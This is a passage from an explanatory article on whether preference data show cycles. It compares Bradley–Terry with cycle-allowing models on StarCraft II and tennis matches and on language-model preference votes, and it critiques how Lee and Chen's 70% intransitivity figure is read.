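The vector part of the hybrid is purely circular only if the answers' vectors average to zero. Otherwise, some answers win on the vector part more often than they lose, and it acts partly as another score. Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in the Gemma-based hybrid with two-number vectors. This average has a length of 0.53, compared with 1 if all the vectors were identical. The researchers acknowledge that the vector part may therefore carry some transitive signal.

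The improvement over Bradley–Terry could then come from more flexible scoring of answers. The team could have tested this by comparing the hybrid with a plain two-number vector model whose second numbers must be positive. That model keeps the pair multipliers but cannot represent a cycle. If the hybrid still predicted better on triples with verdicts on all three pairs, the extra accuracy would be harder to explain without cycles.

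### A game with cycles and a game without

Sports data allow the same test where there is a known reason to expect cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) compared Bradley–Terry with a model that allows cycles, using professional matches in StarCraft II (a strategy video game) and men's tennis.

Their model estimates a table of log-odds, one for each pair of players. Without some restriction, the data would give no information about pairs who have never met. Lee and Chen therefore limit the table's nuclear norm, the combined strength of the separate patterns that make up the table. Each pattern corresponds to one pair of numbers in a vector model, and Bradley–Terry needs only one pattern. The limit rules out many strong patterns but allows a few strong ones and many weak ones, so the researchers do not have to fix the length of the vectors in advance.

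They trained the model on 50% of the matches, chose the limit using another 20%, and tested the model on the remaining 30%. The best limit, relative to the number of players, was about seven times looser for StarCraft than for tennis.

| | StarCraft II, 2010–2016 | Men's tennis, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
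| Results predicted by Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Results predicted by the model that allows cycles | 76.6% | 65.2% |

Allowing cycles raised accuracy by 5.3 points in StarCraft and lowered it by 0.6 in tennis. Lee and Chen's measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit the test matches also improved in StarCraft and worsened in tennis.

The proposed explanation is that StarCraft players choose among units that counter one another, so a strategy can beat one opponent and lose to a weaker one. Tennis players cannot change much between matches, and professionals may need to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness. The small loss in tennis comes from estimating a more flexible table when one score per player is enough.

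Changes in players' strength over the six years of StarCraft data could account for part of the gain, since the model ignores dates. If Lee and Chen split the matches at random, some of two players' matches from the same month could be in the training data and others in the test data. A table with an entry for each pair could then pick up which player was in better form that month, but a single score per player for the whole period could not. The tennis data cover 18 years and should have the same problem, yet the flexible model showed no gain there.

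#### What the 70% figure measures

In the fitted StarCraft model, 70% of all triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. Lee and Chen count a triple if player K beats player J more than half the time, yet the third player does at least as well against K as against J. Ignoring exact ties, such a triple violates strong stochastic transitivity. This can happen without a cycle, so the 70% is not the share of triples that form cycles.

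If the log-odds in the table were independent random numbers centred on zero, 25% of triples would be cycles. In two thirds of the others, the largest of the three log-odds would not be the one between the best and worst players, which violates the strong condition. In total, 75% of triples would violate it, so the 70% is close to what a table with no ranking would give. Only 1.9% of pairs had met, so nearly all of these triples include at least one pair whose probability the model inferred from other matches.

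The evidence for intransitivity in StarCraft is therefore the large gain on held-out matches, not the 70%. The rules of the game are a plausible cause of that gain, and earlier work by Chen and Joachims on similar StarCraft data also suggested that a strict ranking fits poorly.

Allowing cycles seems to help little in predicting Arena votes, as in tennis. Xing's test rejects a single score per language model, but the more flexible statistical models that Bakshi and colleagues fitted, including a vector model, predicted held-out votes almost no better. This is evidence against strong cycles among whole language models, but not against cycles among answers to particular prompts. The reward benchmarks cannot detect those cycles either, because they rarely or never include verdicts on all three pairs among three answers.
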